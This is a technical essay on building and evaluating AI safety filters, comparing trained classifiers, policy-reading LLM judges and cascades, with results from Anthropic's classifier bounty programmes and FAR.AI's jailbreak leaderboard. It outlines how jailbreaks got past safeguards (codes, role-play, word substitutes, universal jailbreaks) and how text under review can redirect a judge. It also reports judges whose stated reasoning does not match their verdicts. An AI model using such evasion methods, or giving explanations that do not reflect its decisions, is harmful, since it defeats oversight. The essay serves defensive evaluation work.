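Hart describes two fathers who teach their sons to behave in church. One tells his son that every man must take off his hat. The other takes off his own hat and says this is the right way to behave. The second boy has to work out whether it matters which hand he uses, how quickly he moves or where he puts the hat. The bank starts with a stated rule, like the first father, but trains its filter by example, like the second. Annotators know why a message breaks the rule, but the training program receives only the text and the label, so it can learn incidental cues, such as the word "recommend".

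*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that annotators usually don't record which guideline they applied to each example. It proposes storing the guideline alongside the label. This takes more of the annotators' time, but it lets staff trace a bad label to the guideline behind it.

Developers can also choose examples that make the reason for a label easier to learn. *HaloGuard 1.0* divides its written policy into 46 parts with 2,940 subcategories. For each harmful subcategory, language models wrote harmless counterparts on the same topic, with similar vocabulary but a different purpose. The bank could pair "Should I put my £40,000 in the global equity fund?" with "Where can I read about the charges before I put £40,000 in the global equity fund?" Since both messages mention the money and the fund, neither detail predicts the label. The pairs still depend on how the language model interprets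 the policy.

The label set removes more detail. Annotators who can choose only "permitted" or "violating" give the same label to a personal recommendation and to a request for help hiding income from the tax office. Even a longer list can be too restrictive if annotators must choose only one category. In GuardZoo, the collection assembled by Mo and colleagues, 35% of the unsafe conversations fall into more than one category.

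### Facts that aren't in the prompt

Suppose the bank gets permission to offer targeted support and lets its assistant make suggestions. Its policy might then depend on five yes-or-no questions:

- Is the customer asking what to do with their money?
- Does the customer mention their own circumstances?
- Has the customer agreed to receive targeted support?
- Does the customer belong to a group for which staff have prepared a suggestion?
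- Do the bank's records show a reason to withhold it, such as expensive debts?

Five such questions have 2⁵ = 32 possible sets of answers. The prompt answers only the first two, so the filter can distinguish only four groups of eight cases each. Having 32 labels wouldn't help, because the prompt doesn't contain the information needed to choose among the eight cases in a group.

As with the question "And how much would that be?", the filter has to treat identical messages alike. If the policy permits a suggestion for 70% of the customers who type exactly "What should I do with my savings?", no filter that sees only the text can be wrong less than 30% of the time on this message. Over all traffic, the lowest possible error rate is

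Σ P(x) × min(q(x), 1 − q(x))

where P(x) is the share of prompts with the text x and q(x) is the share of those that the policy permits. If this message made up 2% of the bank's traffic and every other prompt were clear, the minimum would be only 0.6%. That sounds low, but a filter that achieved it would miss every violation among these messages.

An LLM judge or a human expert given the policy and the same text is subject to the same minimum. The remedy is to supply the missing facts. A static classifier can take them as extra inputs, or ordinary software can look up the customer's records and decide whether suggestions are allowed before the filter processes the message. The assistant could also ask the customer a question before answering.

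Fixed categories cause a separate problem even when the filter has every relevant fact. If the bank's labels are "general information" and "personal recommendation", neither fits a suggestion made to a whole group. A person with the customer's records could recognise it as targeted support, but the filter has no label for that. Adding one would solve this problem, but it would not help with the identical messages about savings.

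### Relabelling after a policy change

The bank had several regulatory reasons to revisit its labels within about a year. The FCA's *PS25/22* records that the regulator confirmed the targeted support rules on 26 February 2026 and that they took effect on 6 April. On 25 March, the FCA's *CP26/10* (2026) opened a consultation on simpler advice, and the final rules followed on 2 December, to take effect in June 2027. The law firm A&O Shearman counts over 100 pages of amendments for targeted support alone, affecting more than 16 parts of the FCA's handbook. Some parts of the amending instrument took effect on 2 March 2026, and others start as late as April 2027.

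A bank doesn't have to offer every service the rules allow. If it adds one, the developers of a fine-tuned guard usually have to collect new training data and fine-tune it again, as Ronchetti describes. Even a guard that compares prompts with stored examples, like the one he tested, would need new examples.

Suppose the bank has 20,000 labelled examples, of which 4,000 are violations under a policy that banned all suggestions. Once the bank offers targeted support, some of the 4,000 become permissible. If three annotators each spend a minute on every violation, checking them takes 200 hours of annotator time. If the annotators had recorded which guideline they applied, staff might find that only 900 examples depended on the guideline that changed, and checking those would take 45 hours. Some examples can't be relabelled because nobody stored the customer's records with the message, so the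 bank will have to replace those examples with new ones.

Adding new examples without correcting the old ones may not change what the filter blocks. Say 600 old examples of one kind of request are labelled "violating", and the bank adds 200 similar ones labelled "permitted". If the filter can't distinguish the old requests from the new ones, the score that minimises the training loss is the share labelled "violating", 600/800 = 0.75. That is still above the bank's threshold of 0.70, so the filter would keep blocking these requests. The bank would need to add at least 258 "permitted" examples to bring the score below the threshold.

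The test set needs correcting as well. If 5% of its labels are out of date, a filter that perfectly follows the new policy will score 95% and one that perfectly follows the old policy will score 100%, so an operator who trusted the test would keep the old filter.

Some policy changes need no relabelling if the labels describe what kind of reply a customer wants instead of whether the bank permits it. With separate labels for general information, group suggestions and personal recommendations, the bank could allow group suggestions by changing one setting. Merging two labels is just as easy. Splitting one takes more work, because the old examples aren't marked with the new distinction. If the bank decides to offer limited scope advice in 2027, someone will have to reread every example labelled "personal recommendation" to separate recommendations on a single decision from those that require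 a full review.

### Label sets that don't match

Operators can avoid this work by downloading a guard or a dataset, but then they inherit someone else's categories. *HaloGuard 1.0* notes that collected datasets often reflect the labelling policy of their source rather than that of the service that will use the filter. The public dataset Aegis 2.0 covers the area the bank needs, regulated advice, but it dates from 2025, before the UK's targeted support rules took effect, so its labels can't reliably separate a permitted group suggestion from a personal recommendation.

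Researchers have the same difficulty when they compare guards. *UniGuard* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) converts each guard's labels to "safe" or "unsafe" to score them all on one scale. This is simple when every category clearly belongs on one side, but Qwen3Guard also has a "controversial" label. If it called 10% of prompts unsafe and another 10% controversial, counting the controversial prompts as unsafe would raise the share it blocked from 10% to 20%.

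Combining datasets while keeping detailed categories takes more work. The datasets in GuardZoo used different names for similar violations, and some recorded only whether a conversation was safe. Mo and colleagues matched overlapping categories, which left 19, then merged those that often occurred together, such as hate speech and discrimination, to reach 15. They relabelled every conversation because converting the old labels directly to the new ones introduced errors.

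A shared list of categories didn't remove disagreement. The language models that did the first round of labelling agreed completely on only 62% of the conversations, though this strict measure required the same verdict and exactly the same categories. Existing guards also had trouble with the new list. Llama Guard 3's F1 score for naming the category rose from 13.8 to 70.4 after Mo and colleagues fine-tuned it on the new labels.

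### Rules that translate well

Many rules don't have these problems. For example, the bank might want to stop customers from pasting full card numbers into the chat. Card numbers have known lengths and end in a check digit, so software can test for them without a trained classifier. It doubles every second digit from the right, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, adds up all the digits and checks that the total is a multiple of 10. About one in ten random numbers passes, so the test produces some false alarms, but it needs no customer records and the format rarely changes.

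Hart explains that detailed rules work where an act is easy to recognise and matters so much that the surrounding facts rarely change how people judge it. His example is the rule against killing, which has a few exceptions, such as self-defence, that lawmakers can list in advance. The bank will want to hide a card number whether the customer is reporting a theft or paying a bill, but it can't judge an investment suggestion without knowing who will receive it and why.

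Fixed labels also make a filter easier to check. Everyone who sends the same text to the same version gets the same verdict, although rewording the text may change it. Staff can count the errors under each label and compare two versions on the same examples. Röttger and colleagues add that written guidelines let outsiders see and challenge the interpretation of a rule that the labels are based on. A label alone doesn't explain why the filter blocked a particular customer's message. But if the bank had stored a guideline with every training example, staff handling a complaint could look up the most similar examples and see which part of the policy annotators had applied to them.

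## Models that read the policy at run time

A static classifier learns a policy only through labelled examples, while an LLM judge receives the policy as text each time it checks a message. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two judges, with about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, that anyone can download and run. Each reads a policy and the content to check (a prompt, a reply or a whole chat), then writes its reasoning followed by a verdict.

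### From policy text to verdict

The bank's policy might read: "Explaining what a product is counts as information and is allowed. Telling customers what to do with their own money is a violation, even if the reply names no product." The bank's software would put this text in the judge's instructions, followed by the customer's message and the question of whether the customer is asking for a violation. If the message is "I'm 58 with £40,000 in my current account. What would you do in my place?", the judge's reasoning might be that the customer has described their own finances and wants someone to choose for them, and it would then output 1, meaning a violation.

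OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends dividing a policy into four parts: instructions for answering, definitions, criteria for violating and permitted content, and four to six short examples near the boundary. The operator can also set how much reasoning the judge does.

The judge uses the same weights for every policy and receives the particular policy with each message. OpenAI trained its internal version, called Safety Reasoner, by rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts, which taught it to apply policies in general. When the bank starts to offer targeted support, its staff can add a sentence to the policy that permits it. With a classifier, they would need to recheck thousands of labels and then retrain the model.

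### The case for judges

Advocates of LLM judges, including F5 and OpenAI, argue that a judge can weigh context. The question "How do people hide income from the tax office?" might come from a journalist or a tax evader, and a judge can use the rest of the conversation and the policy's definitions to decide which is more likely. A judge can also follow an exception that the policy states in a sentence, whereas a classifier needs enough labelled examples of the exception to learn it.

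The advocates' third argument is speed. OpenAI says it can update Safety Reasoner's policies faster than it could retrain a classifier. When the company launches a model, it often starts with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns about the risks. Staff can also test a draft policy on old messages before adopting it. *CourtGuard* (2026) describes a system that applies new policies without training, and reports that such a system can find wrong labels in existing datasets and help annotators.

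Finally, a judge can cite the rule it applied, which would help the bank's staff answer a complaint. OpenAI recommends judges mainly when harms are new or changing, the subject is too nuanced for small classifiers, operators have few examples, or good, explainable labels matter more than speed.

### Accuracy with only a written policy

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares the two safeguard models with the general models they came from, with Safety Reasoner and with GPT-5 Thinking. In an internal test, each model received several policies at once, and OpenAI counted an answer as correct only if it matched the expert labels under every policy. The other two tests used public datasets.

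| Model | Correct under every policy | OpenAI's 2022 moderation set (F1) | ToxicChat (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8 | 81.3 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 43.2% | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4 | 76.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7 | 75.9 |

The scores in the first column understate accuracy on individual policies. If the test used five policies and errors were independent, 46.3% would correspond to about 86% accuracy on each policy. Training on policy questions raised the scores by 11 to 14 percentage points over the original gpt-oss models, so applying a written policy is partly a skill that models have to learn.

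Every model in the table is a language model, so the results don't show how a dedicated classifier would compare. But OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and that training one may be worthwhile for more complex risks. F5 takes nearly the opposite view, that complex policies call for a language model.

Published ToxicChat scores fit OpenAI's account. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) lists an F1 score of 82.2 for a classifier trained on that dataset. Two versions of another classifier, trained on other datasets, scored 61.7 and 70.0. The two gpt-oss-safeguard models, working from a short handwritten policy, scored 79.3 and 79.9. The comparison is loose because the scores come from different teams, but it suggests that a judge is a good choice for an operator without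 matching examples, and that a classifier can do slightly better once the operator has them.

### Policies the model was not trained on

If applying policies is a learned skill, it may not carry over to new kinds of policy. Pham and colleagues tested this on PolicyGuardBench and DynaBench, which supply a policy with each case, and on ATBench, which contains records of AI agents at work. PolicyGuard and DynaGuard are guard models trained to detect violations of policies supplied at run time, while Qwen3Guard is a general safety guard.

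| Model | PolicyGuardBench (F1) | DynaBench (F1) | ATBench (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyGuard 4B | 87.6 | 72.0 | 7.1 |
| DynaGuard | 59.3 | 75.5 | 60.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 81.8 | 76.9 | 66.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63.0 | 75.3 | 61.9 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 8.0 | 70.4 | 8.3 |
| UniGuard 0.6B | 64.8 | 74.9 | 66.4 |

PolicyGuard did best on the benchmark that matches its training and nearly failed on agent records. DynaGuard also did best on its own benchmark, and scored 16 points lower on PolicyGuardBench. A guard that accepts any policy can therefore still apply unfamiliar ones badly, just as a classifier can fail on unfamiliar prompts. Even these scores may overstate how well some models work, because a filter that flagged everything would have an F1 score of 66.7 if half the cases in a test were violations.

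Pham and colleagues built their own model, UniGuard, from the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, which scored 4.3 on PolicyGuardBench and 56.7 on DynaBench. They put each of 1,000 safety cases into several formats, such as a prompt, a conversation or an agent's log, and trained the model to treat the versions alike. UniGuard reads a policy and uses a simple classifier as its last step to produce a score, without writing out any reasoning. It came close to Claude Sonnet 4.5 on both policy benchmarks. A filter therefore needn't be large or write out its reasoning to accept a policy at run time, although GPT-5.2 did much better on PolicyGuardBench and newer models may do better still.

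Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, produced in partnership with NVIDIA, also tests guards that take a policy. But the company wrote one broad policy for each type of guard and used it unchanged on all three datasets, so the results measure general safety screening. The company says future benchmarks should test, among other things, the ability to follow a policy supplied at run time.

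### Whether reasoning helps

Unlike most classifiers, judges read a policy and write out their reasoning. Islam and colleagues studied the effect of reasoning in guards that learn their labels from examples. Their 8-billion-parameter guard, ARBITER, writes the best argument that a prompt is harmless, then the best argument that it is harmful, and compares the two before giving a label. This reasoning takes at most 88 tokens in total.

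They also changed the training loss. Ordinary training averages the error over every token, so the one or two tokens that state the verdict count for little beside the reasoning. Islam and colleagues instead average the error separately for the reasoning, the verdict and other parts, then combine these averages. They trained guards on one dataset and tested them on the other two, with these F1 scores:

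| Trained on | Tested on | No reasoning | Plain reasoning, ordinary loss | ARBITER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | WildGuardMix | 82.8 | 79.8 | 84.4 |
| Aegis 2.0 | ToxicChat | 71.5 | 58.7 | 71.9 |
| WildGuardMix | Aegis 2.0 | 81.7 | 81.0 | 81.9 |
| WildGuardMix | ToxicChat | 71.9 | 67.4 | 68.8 |
| ToxicChat | Aegis 2.0 | 73.7 | 47.0 | 80.1 |
| ToxicChat | WildGuardMix | 70.3 | 70.1 | 73.9 |

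Plain reasoning made the guard worse in every row, by an average of 8 points. ARBITER beat the guard without reasoning by an average of 1.5 points, but most of that gain came from the guards trained on ToxicChat. With the new loss, plain reasoning averaged 75.1, about the same as the 75.3 for the guard without reasoning. The new loss therefore seems to have offset the drop from plain reasoning, and the two-sided argument added a little more. Islam and colleagues didn't test the new loss without reasoning, so some of ARBITER's advantage may not come from reasoning.

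ARBITER also remained sensitive to the source of the prompts. The version trained on WildGuardMix wrongly blocked 6% of that dataset's harmless prompts and 38% of those in Aegis 2.0. Part of the increase may reflect different labelling rules, which a guard can't infer by reasoning alone.

### Time and money

On one data-centre graphics chip, ARBITER took 0.664 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.067 seconds for a guard without reasoning. Islam and colleagues cite NVIDIA researchers who found that unrestricted reasoning added 171% to a guard's response time, while one-sentence reasoning added 35%. At OpenAI, safety reasoning has used up to 16% of the total computing for some recent launches.

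Decision models are meant to avoid much of this cost. They take written criteria and content, and return a probability without writing any text. They answer in a few hundred milliseconds, according to *How System One Models Like Jev Change Enterprise AI Architecture* (Waehner, 2026). TypeSafe's Jev was the first to attract wide attention, and *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model* (Smith, 2026) reported in October that Microsoft had released a competitor. Benchmark Heaven's *Jev-class models* (2026) puts the cost of 1,000 decisions at about $0.04 for Jev and between $0.24 and $0.59 for three general language models. The site is small and tested general decisions, so these prices are only a rough guide to the cost of safety screening.

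Red Hat has compared Jev with guardrails on safety, cost and response time. *Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails* (Cyril, 2026) presents the choice as a trade-off between the flexibility of LLM judges and the reliability and portability of other guardrails. Red Hat has a commercial interest in the result because the guardrails in the comparison are its own.

An operator who doesn't train a decision model still needs some labelled examples to set its threshold. *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (Saha, 2026) gives the example of a model that scores every failure at 0.40 and every success at 0.10. The model separates them perfectly, but at the usual default threshold of 0.50 it flags none of the failures. Saha tested six decision models on 100 logs from an apartment-leasing assistant. Only three could find at least 80% of the failures with at least 80% of their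 flags correct.

### Where judges fail

A judge can miss the same inputs as a classifier. The LLM judge that Biswas tested did worst on the harmless-looking planted instructions that the small detectors also missed. Judges don't always handle context better than classifiers, either, since Hu and colleagues' small conversation classifier beat Claude Opus 4.7. A judge also can't apply a rule about a customer's debts without the customer's records.

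A judge may also follow instructions in the text it is judging. A classifier that only produces a score can't carry out an instruction, although the wording may still change its score. OpenAI tested whether a user's message could make its models say a phrase that higher-priority instructions had told them to withhold. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard resisted 72.8% of the time and the smaller one 51.2%, compared with 78.0% and 63.9% for the models they came from. The test used ordinary chat, so it doesn't measure how often someone could change a verdict. But the weakness could matter there too, because the judge receives the text it is checking where a user's message would normally go. Artificial Analysis told the gpt-oss-safeguard models never to follow instructions inside the message, but didn't measure how much this helped.

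Verdicts also depend on how staff word the policy. OpenAI's guide says that gpt-oss-safeguard can handle policies of about 10,000 tokens, but that early tests suggest 400 to 600 works best. Applying several policies at once causes a small but meaningful loss of accuracy. The guide also advises against words such as "generally" and "usually". The bank would have to condense the rules into a few hundred words, when the amendments for targeted support alone exceed 100 pages. Whoever writes the summary must interpret the rules, as people who write annotation guidelines do, and a requirement that advice be "suitable" remains as open to interpretation as before.

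A small edit to the policy can change verdicts on messages it wasn't meant to affect, so staff should run each new version on a labelled test set before using it. The bank avoids relabelling its training data but still has to keep its test labels up to date.

The explanations need checking as well. OpenAI warns that the judge's reasoning can contain invented content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy. In Islam and colleagues' study, two people reviewed ARBITER's reasoning on 200 prompts and found that its final label matched the conclusion of its reasoning in only about 85% of cases. If the bank quoted such reasoning to a customer, it might give a reason that didn't produce the verdict.

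Finally, a judge model does not change between releases. Editing the policy changes which content the judge should block, but the judge may still fail to interpret a new code or an unfamiliar language. Adding an example to the policy may help the judge recognize a disguise that staff have already identified. When the developer releases a new version, the same policy may produce different verdicts, so staff have to retest the policy.

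### Adding examples without retraining

Nearest-neighbour guards offer another way to change a filter's verdicts while its weights stay frozen. They compare each prompt with stored, labelled examples, and staff can add or relabel an example at any time. In kNNGuard, which Ronchetti tested, the 13 most similar examples vote on each prompt:

score = Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ, with wᵢ = 1/dᵢ

Here yᵢ is 1 for a prohibited example and 0 for a permitted one, and dᵢ is its distance from the prompt, so closer examples have more influence. If only three examples voted, a prohibited one at distance 0.1 and permitted ones at 0.2 and 0.4 would have weights of 10, 5 and 2.5, giving a score of 10/17.5, or 0.57. With 13 voters at equal distances, the bank's threshold of 0.70 would require ten prohibited examples, so adding one new example would rarely be enough to reach it.

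*GuardrailAgent* shows how fast such a memory can grow. When its check on replies catches an attack that its check on prompts missed, the system stores the prompt for future comparisons. Starting with no stored examples, it raised its detection rate from 3.3% to 80% after about 90 attack prompts. It can't learn this way from attacks that both checks miss. The full system caught every attack that used either of two fixed templates, but only 70% to 77% of attacks from an automated method that keeps rewriting its prompts.

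Long prompts are harder to classify. The complete kNNGuard lost less on them than the part that compares a model's internal signals, with its AUC falling from 0.78 on short prompts to 0.72 on long ones. Adding longer examples raised the long-prompt AUC to 0.89. The harmful topics in that test ran through whole prompts, but Ronchetti's other task was to check whether a passage supported an answer, which can depend on one sentence. On that task, the AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.56 as the text got longer, and adding longer examples raised it only to 0.61. A nearest-neighbour guard may therefore miss a single prohibited request inside a long document.

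### Sending uncertain cases to a judge

An operator can keep the speed of a classifier and still use a judge for difficult prompts. In a cascade, a cheap classifier decides the clear cases and forwards the uncertain ones. *What’s the difference between guardrails & evaluators?* suggests that slow judges might be feasible in this role if they handle only a minority of borderline cases. If the classifier costs c₁ per prompt, the judge costs c₂, and the classifier forwards a share f of prompts, then

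average cost = c₁ + f × c₂

With Islam and colleagues' times of 0.067 seconds for the first stage and 0.664 for the second, a system that forwards one prompt in ten would average 0.133 seconds per prompt, a fifth of the time needed to run the second stage on every prompt. Each forwarded prompt would still take 0.731 seconds because it goes through both stages. At Benchmark Heaven's prices, screening a million prompts would cost between $242 and $594 with a general language model alone, and between $64 and $99 with Jev as the first stage and one prompt in ten forwarded.

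The time saved depends on how well the classifier's confidence reflects its accuracy. Pham and colleagues had UniGuard decide only the cases it was confident about. After training that penalised misplaced confidence, it decided an average of 76% of cases, compared with 39% without that training. An operator would forward the other 24% of prompts with the training, for an average time of 0.23 seconds, or 61% without it, for an average of 0.47 seconds. The version that forwarded more cases did better on the ones it kept, so the extra time improved accuracy somewhat.

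A cascade can't correct violations that the classifier confidently passes. If the classifier blocks a share B of violations outright and forwards a share U, and the judge catches a share J of those, then

detection rate = B + U × J

Suppose the bank's classifier blocks 600 of 1,000 violations, forwards 250 to a judge and confidently passes 150. If the judge catches 90% of the forwarded ones, the total caught rises to 825. Even a perfect judge would raise the total only to 850, because the other 150 never reach the judge. The near-zero scores in *Confidently Wrong* showed that such misses can be common. Forwarding prompts with very low scores would catch some of them, but would also send the judge much of the harmless traffic.

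OpenAI reduces this problem by giving the first stage an easier task. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, small classifiers decide only whether content concerns the subject, and they are tuned to miss very little. Safety Reasoner then decides whether that content breaks the policy. The bank could forward every message about investments in the same way. If these made up 8% of its traffic, the average time would be 0.12 seconds. A confident miss would then happen only if the classifier failed to recognize that a message was about investments. That could still happen with a disguised message, or with "And how much would that be?" if the classifier didn't receive the earlier messages.

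The first stage of GuardrailAgent's prompt check can block a prompt that resembles a stored attack but can't approve any prompt, so a second stage examines everything that isn't blocked. This keeps the first stage from letting a harmful prompt skip the second, but the slower second stage has to process nearly all the harmless traffic.

OpenAI sometimes runs its judge after the user has received a reply, which avoids the delay but may let some harm through. The bank could also run the judge afterward, on a random 1% of passed messages, to estimate its number of confident misses. With 150 such misses a day, the daily sample would contain one or two on average, so a reliable estimate would take weeks.

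## How maintained classifier systems have held up

Anthropic uses trained classifiers, with no LLM judge, at every stage of the cascade that stops its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The weights stay frozen between releases, so each version is a static classifier, but Anthropic pays outsiders to attack the system and uses what they find to improve the next version. The results are the strongest evidence that trained classifiers are still worth developing.

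### From written rules to a trained filter

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) explains how Anthropic built the first version. Staff begin by writing a constitution, a plain-language list of what the filter should block and what it should allow. For chemical weapons, the blocked categories include purifying restricted chemicals, and the allowed ones include explaining school chemistry and listing common medicines.

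A language model trained to be helpful but not to refuse then writes prompts for every category, along with harmful and harmless replies. Another model removes any refusals. Software varies the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. A language model also generates new attacks, some spanning several messages, from descriptions of old ones. To limit false alarms, the researchers add harmless prompts from contractors.

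They fine-tune two language models on these examples. The first screens prompts, and it also learns to block attempts to agree on a code for the reply. The second screens the reply as Claude writes it. After each token, it estimates the chance that the complete reply will be harmful, and the system stops the reply as soon as one estimate exceeds the threshold. A single high score therefore decides the outcome, and the training reflects this by using

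p = (1 − ω)s + ωm

where s is the score at the current token and m is the highest score so far. The weight ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. Early on, the model learns from its error at every token, which keeps training stable. Later, one false alarm in a harmless reply counts against every token after it.

### Two rounds of attacks

Anthropic first tested a prototype by offering rewards of up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly every prohibited question in a subject. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months. They worked on ten questions, and an answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards gave.

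None of the 113 reports that participants submitted answered all ten questions, though nine answered more than six. The programmer Simon Willison objected on his blog that a partial jailbreak would also reveal worrying gaps. Many of the partial successes were weaker than they looked, because participants had softened the question until it was almost harmless or obtained very long replies that happened to cover enough of the marking scheme. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the unprotected model gave, no report answered more than five questions.

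The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so Anthropic could not have used it in a product. For the next version, the researchers added many more harmless categories and used smaller classifiers. In an automated test on chemical weapons, Claude alone blocked 14% of jailbreak attempts, and Claude with the classifiers blocked over 95%. In a sample of 5,000 conversations with real users, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points (19 conversations), which was not statistically significant. The classifiers raised computing costs by 23.7%.

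The same test included three LLM judges made by prompting Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One wrote out its reasoning and another received 32 examples. The trained classifiers blocked more attacks than any of the judges, added fewer refusals and cost less to run. This contradicts F5's general preference for language models, at least for a narrow subject with plenty of training examples. But the judges used a model from 2024, and the researchers chose the classifiers' thresholds using their own collection of jailbreaks, which may have helped the classifiers.

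In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to spend a week trying to get a protected model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic, 339 people made over 300,000 attempts, and nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days. Four people did in the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The successful methods included codes, role-play and harmless substitutes for sensitive words.

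Anthropic did not update the classifiers during that week, so the test shows how a static filter holds up against repeated attempts. An automatic grader also told participants when an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic says that in ordinary use it could have investigated people who kept triggering the classifiers and retrained the classifiers once it found a weakness.

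### Reading the prompt and reply together

Cunningham and colleagues used a cascade to cut the cost of the successor, which reads the prompt and reply together. In the final version, a probe reads Claude's activations during every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two scores:

z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

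The probe can be oversensitive because it only forwards exchanges and never blocks them itself. The table compares four versions. A serious vulnerability is a method that gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight test questions.

| System | Attempts by testers | Serious vulnerabilities | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing, relative to older system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
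| Older system, separate filters | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100% |
| One filter for prompt and reply | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Final system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

Anthropic says the final system uses roughly 1% of the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4. Its refusal rate of 0.05% would mean 500 refusals per million prompts, compared with almost 10,000 wrongful blocks at the 1% false positive rate in the earlier example. Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%, but the version of the older system in the table refused only 0.073% of prompts, which makes the drop about a third.

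The drop in vulnerabilities is also less certain than it looks in the table. At the older system's rate, testers would have found at most one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts about 12% of the time. The three newer systems together had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, and chance alone would produce a result that good about one time in twenty. Both figures understate the uncertainty, because attempts by the same tester resemble each other.

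No tester in the reward programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade, despite an estimated 1,736 hours of work on the final system. Experts outside the programme did find one, but they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

### What the design makes easier

Written rules reduce the labelling work. If the bank began to offer targeted support, its staff could add the new service to a constitution and have a language model write examples on both sides of the boundary, instead of asking annotators to recheck 4,000 old ones. Someone would still have to check that the language model had interpreted the rule correctly, correct the test set and retrain the filter, which often takes Anthropic one to ten days.

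The design also helps against disguised text, because the training examples cover many known disguises and the filter checks both the user's messages and the model's replies. The filter can also catch a request spread over several messages in one conversation. It can't connect requests from separate sessions or accounts, and the limit that Sun and colleagues proved for unlinked accounts applies however well Anthropic trains its classifiers.

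### Four frontier models under the same attacks

Anthropic ran all of those tests on its own system. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, has compared safeguards from several companies. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes FAR.AI's tests of four leading models in June and July 2026. The researchers collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 attacks. Software assembled 1,000 of these at random, and an experienced tester designed the other 500.

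The researchers tested the attacks using 360 requests, 72 in each of five subjects: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosive weapons, and hacking. Running every attack on all 360 would have cost too much, so they tested in three rounds. In the first round, they tried each attack on eight requests per subject and kept it in a subject only if it worked on at least half of them. In the second, they used 24 new requests per subject and again required the attack to work on at least half. In the third, they tried the remaining attacks on all 72 requests in the subject, and called an attack universal if it worked on at least 75% of them.

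| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |

The $14,000 figure comes from FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It is a statistical lower bound on what an attacker with FAR.AI's tools would probably have to spend, if a universal jailbreak exists. FAR.AI plans to update the ranking as companies release new models. F5's separate ranking, published in August 2026, also had Claude Fable 5 at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom.

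Finding no universal jailbreak in 1,000 random attacks doesn't mean that none exists. The techniques can form over 100 million combinations. If 0.3% of these worked, which is at least 300,000 attacks, a random sample of 1,000 would still miss them all about 5% of the time. The automatic graders also missed 23.6% of successful replies in a check against human labels, so an attack that worked on 80% of requests could have scored below 75%.

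FAR.AI also left out adaptive attacks, which revise a prompt after each refusal. Its chief executive, Adam Gleave, says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the test was deliberately not made as hard as possible. Davies (2025) reported in the December talk *State of Jailbreaks* that the UK AI Security Institute, using harder tests, had broken the safeguards of every system it tested, though the time needed to break some models had risen from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. The July results therefore show that two companies can stop a wide range of common attacks, but they don't show that the companies' systems would withstand a patient attacker.

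### How much of the credit belongs to classifiers

FAR.AI tested complete products, so its results don't show how much of the protection came from the classifiers and how much from the models behind them. Timm and colleagues credit the two strong results to more than a year of work on layered defences. They point out that Anthropic introduced its classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and that OpenAI introduced several layers of protection with ChatGPT Agent that July. The timing fits this explanation, but FAR.AI could not check it by removing a layer and repeating the test.

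General ability doesn't seem to explain the gap, since Davies found only a weak relationship between a model's capability and its resistance to jailbreaks (R² = 0.097, or about a tenth of the variation). Basic refusal training isn't enough either, because every model identified almost all the chemical and explosive weapons requests as harmful and refused them when they came without a jailbreak. Reasoning may matter more, because a model that reasons for longer has more chances to detect an attack. The host of The Cognitive Revolution also links Gleave's growing optimism about defences to the rise of reasoning models. But Gemini and Grok still failed at their highest reasoning settings.

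Sharma and colleagues did test the layers separately, using a random tenth of the prompts from their first reward programme:

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | About 16% |
| Refusal training | About 14% |
| Refusal training and prompt classifier | 2% |
| Refusal training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

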